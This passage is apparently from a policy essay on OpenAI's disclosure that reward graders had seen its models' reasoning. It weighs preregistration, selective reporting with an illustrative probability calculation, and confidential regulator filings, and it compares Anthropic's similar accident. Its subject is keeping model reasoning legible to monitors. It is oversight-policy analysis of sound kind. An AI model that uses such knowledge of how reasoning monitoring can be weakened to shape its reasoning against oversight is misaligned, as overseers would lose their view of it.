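OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen its models' reasoning is a useful test of these ideas, because it included several experiments and Redwood Research has listed what was missing. Present rules probably did not require the disclosure. The exposure involved no injury or deception that would make it a critical safety incident in California. The European Commission's Code lists less legible reasoning as an example of information for the Model Report, but OpenAI had concluded that the reasoning was not substantially affected.

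Registration would have helped readers judge the investigation, though it would not have exposed the accident any sooner, because developers can only register what they plan. After finding the exposed graders, OpenAI would have registered its comparison of grader scores, the rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant, each deliberate-exposure experiment, and the properties of the reasoning it intended to measure. Readers would have learned whether it chose those properties before seeing any results, and whether it had planned to rerun the more important model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

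They would also have known whether OpenAI had left out any awkward results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exposure had a real effect and each of several independent tests had a 50% chance of detecting it. If OpenAI ran five tests, the chance that all five found nothing would be $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so five null results would be good evidence of safety. If it ran eight and published five nulls, the chance of having at least five to publish would be

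$$\frac{56+28+8+1}{256} \approx 36\%$$

and the same five results would mean much less. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. But Redwood thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting, and a register would have given that reader something to check.

Outsiders could not calculate $D$, the amount of training on the reasoning that would be equivalent to the exposure, because OpenAI withheld $T$, the total amount of reinforcement learning. The European documentation form already includes total training compute, but it does not list reinforcement learning separately. Under a confidential filing rule, OpenAI would have given the regulator $T$ and measured $e$, the share of exposed scores that the reasoning changed, by altering only the reasoning and rescoring the episodes.

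The regulator could then have published $D$ to the nearest power of ten and kept $e$ and $T$ secret, so that rivals could not work out the size of the run. Readers could have compared that figure with the amounts in OpenAI's deliberate-exposure experiments to see whether those experiments used large enough amounts.

Anthropic would have filed the same figures for its own accident. A regulator with both filings could then have told readers which company's models received more training on their reasoning. Readers don't know this at present, although they do know that a larger share of Anthropic's episodes had exposed graders.
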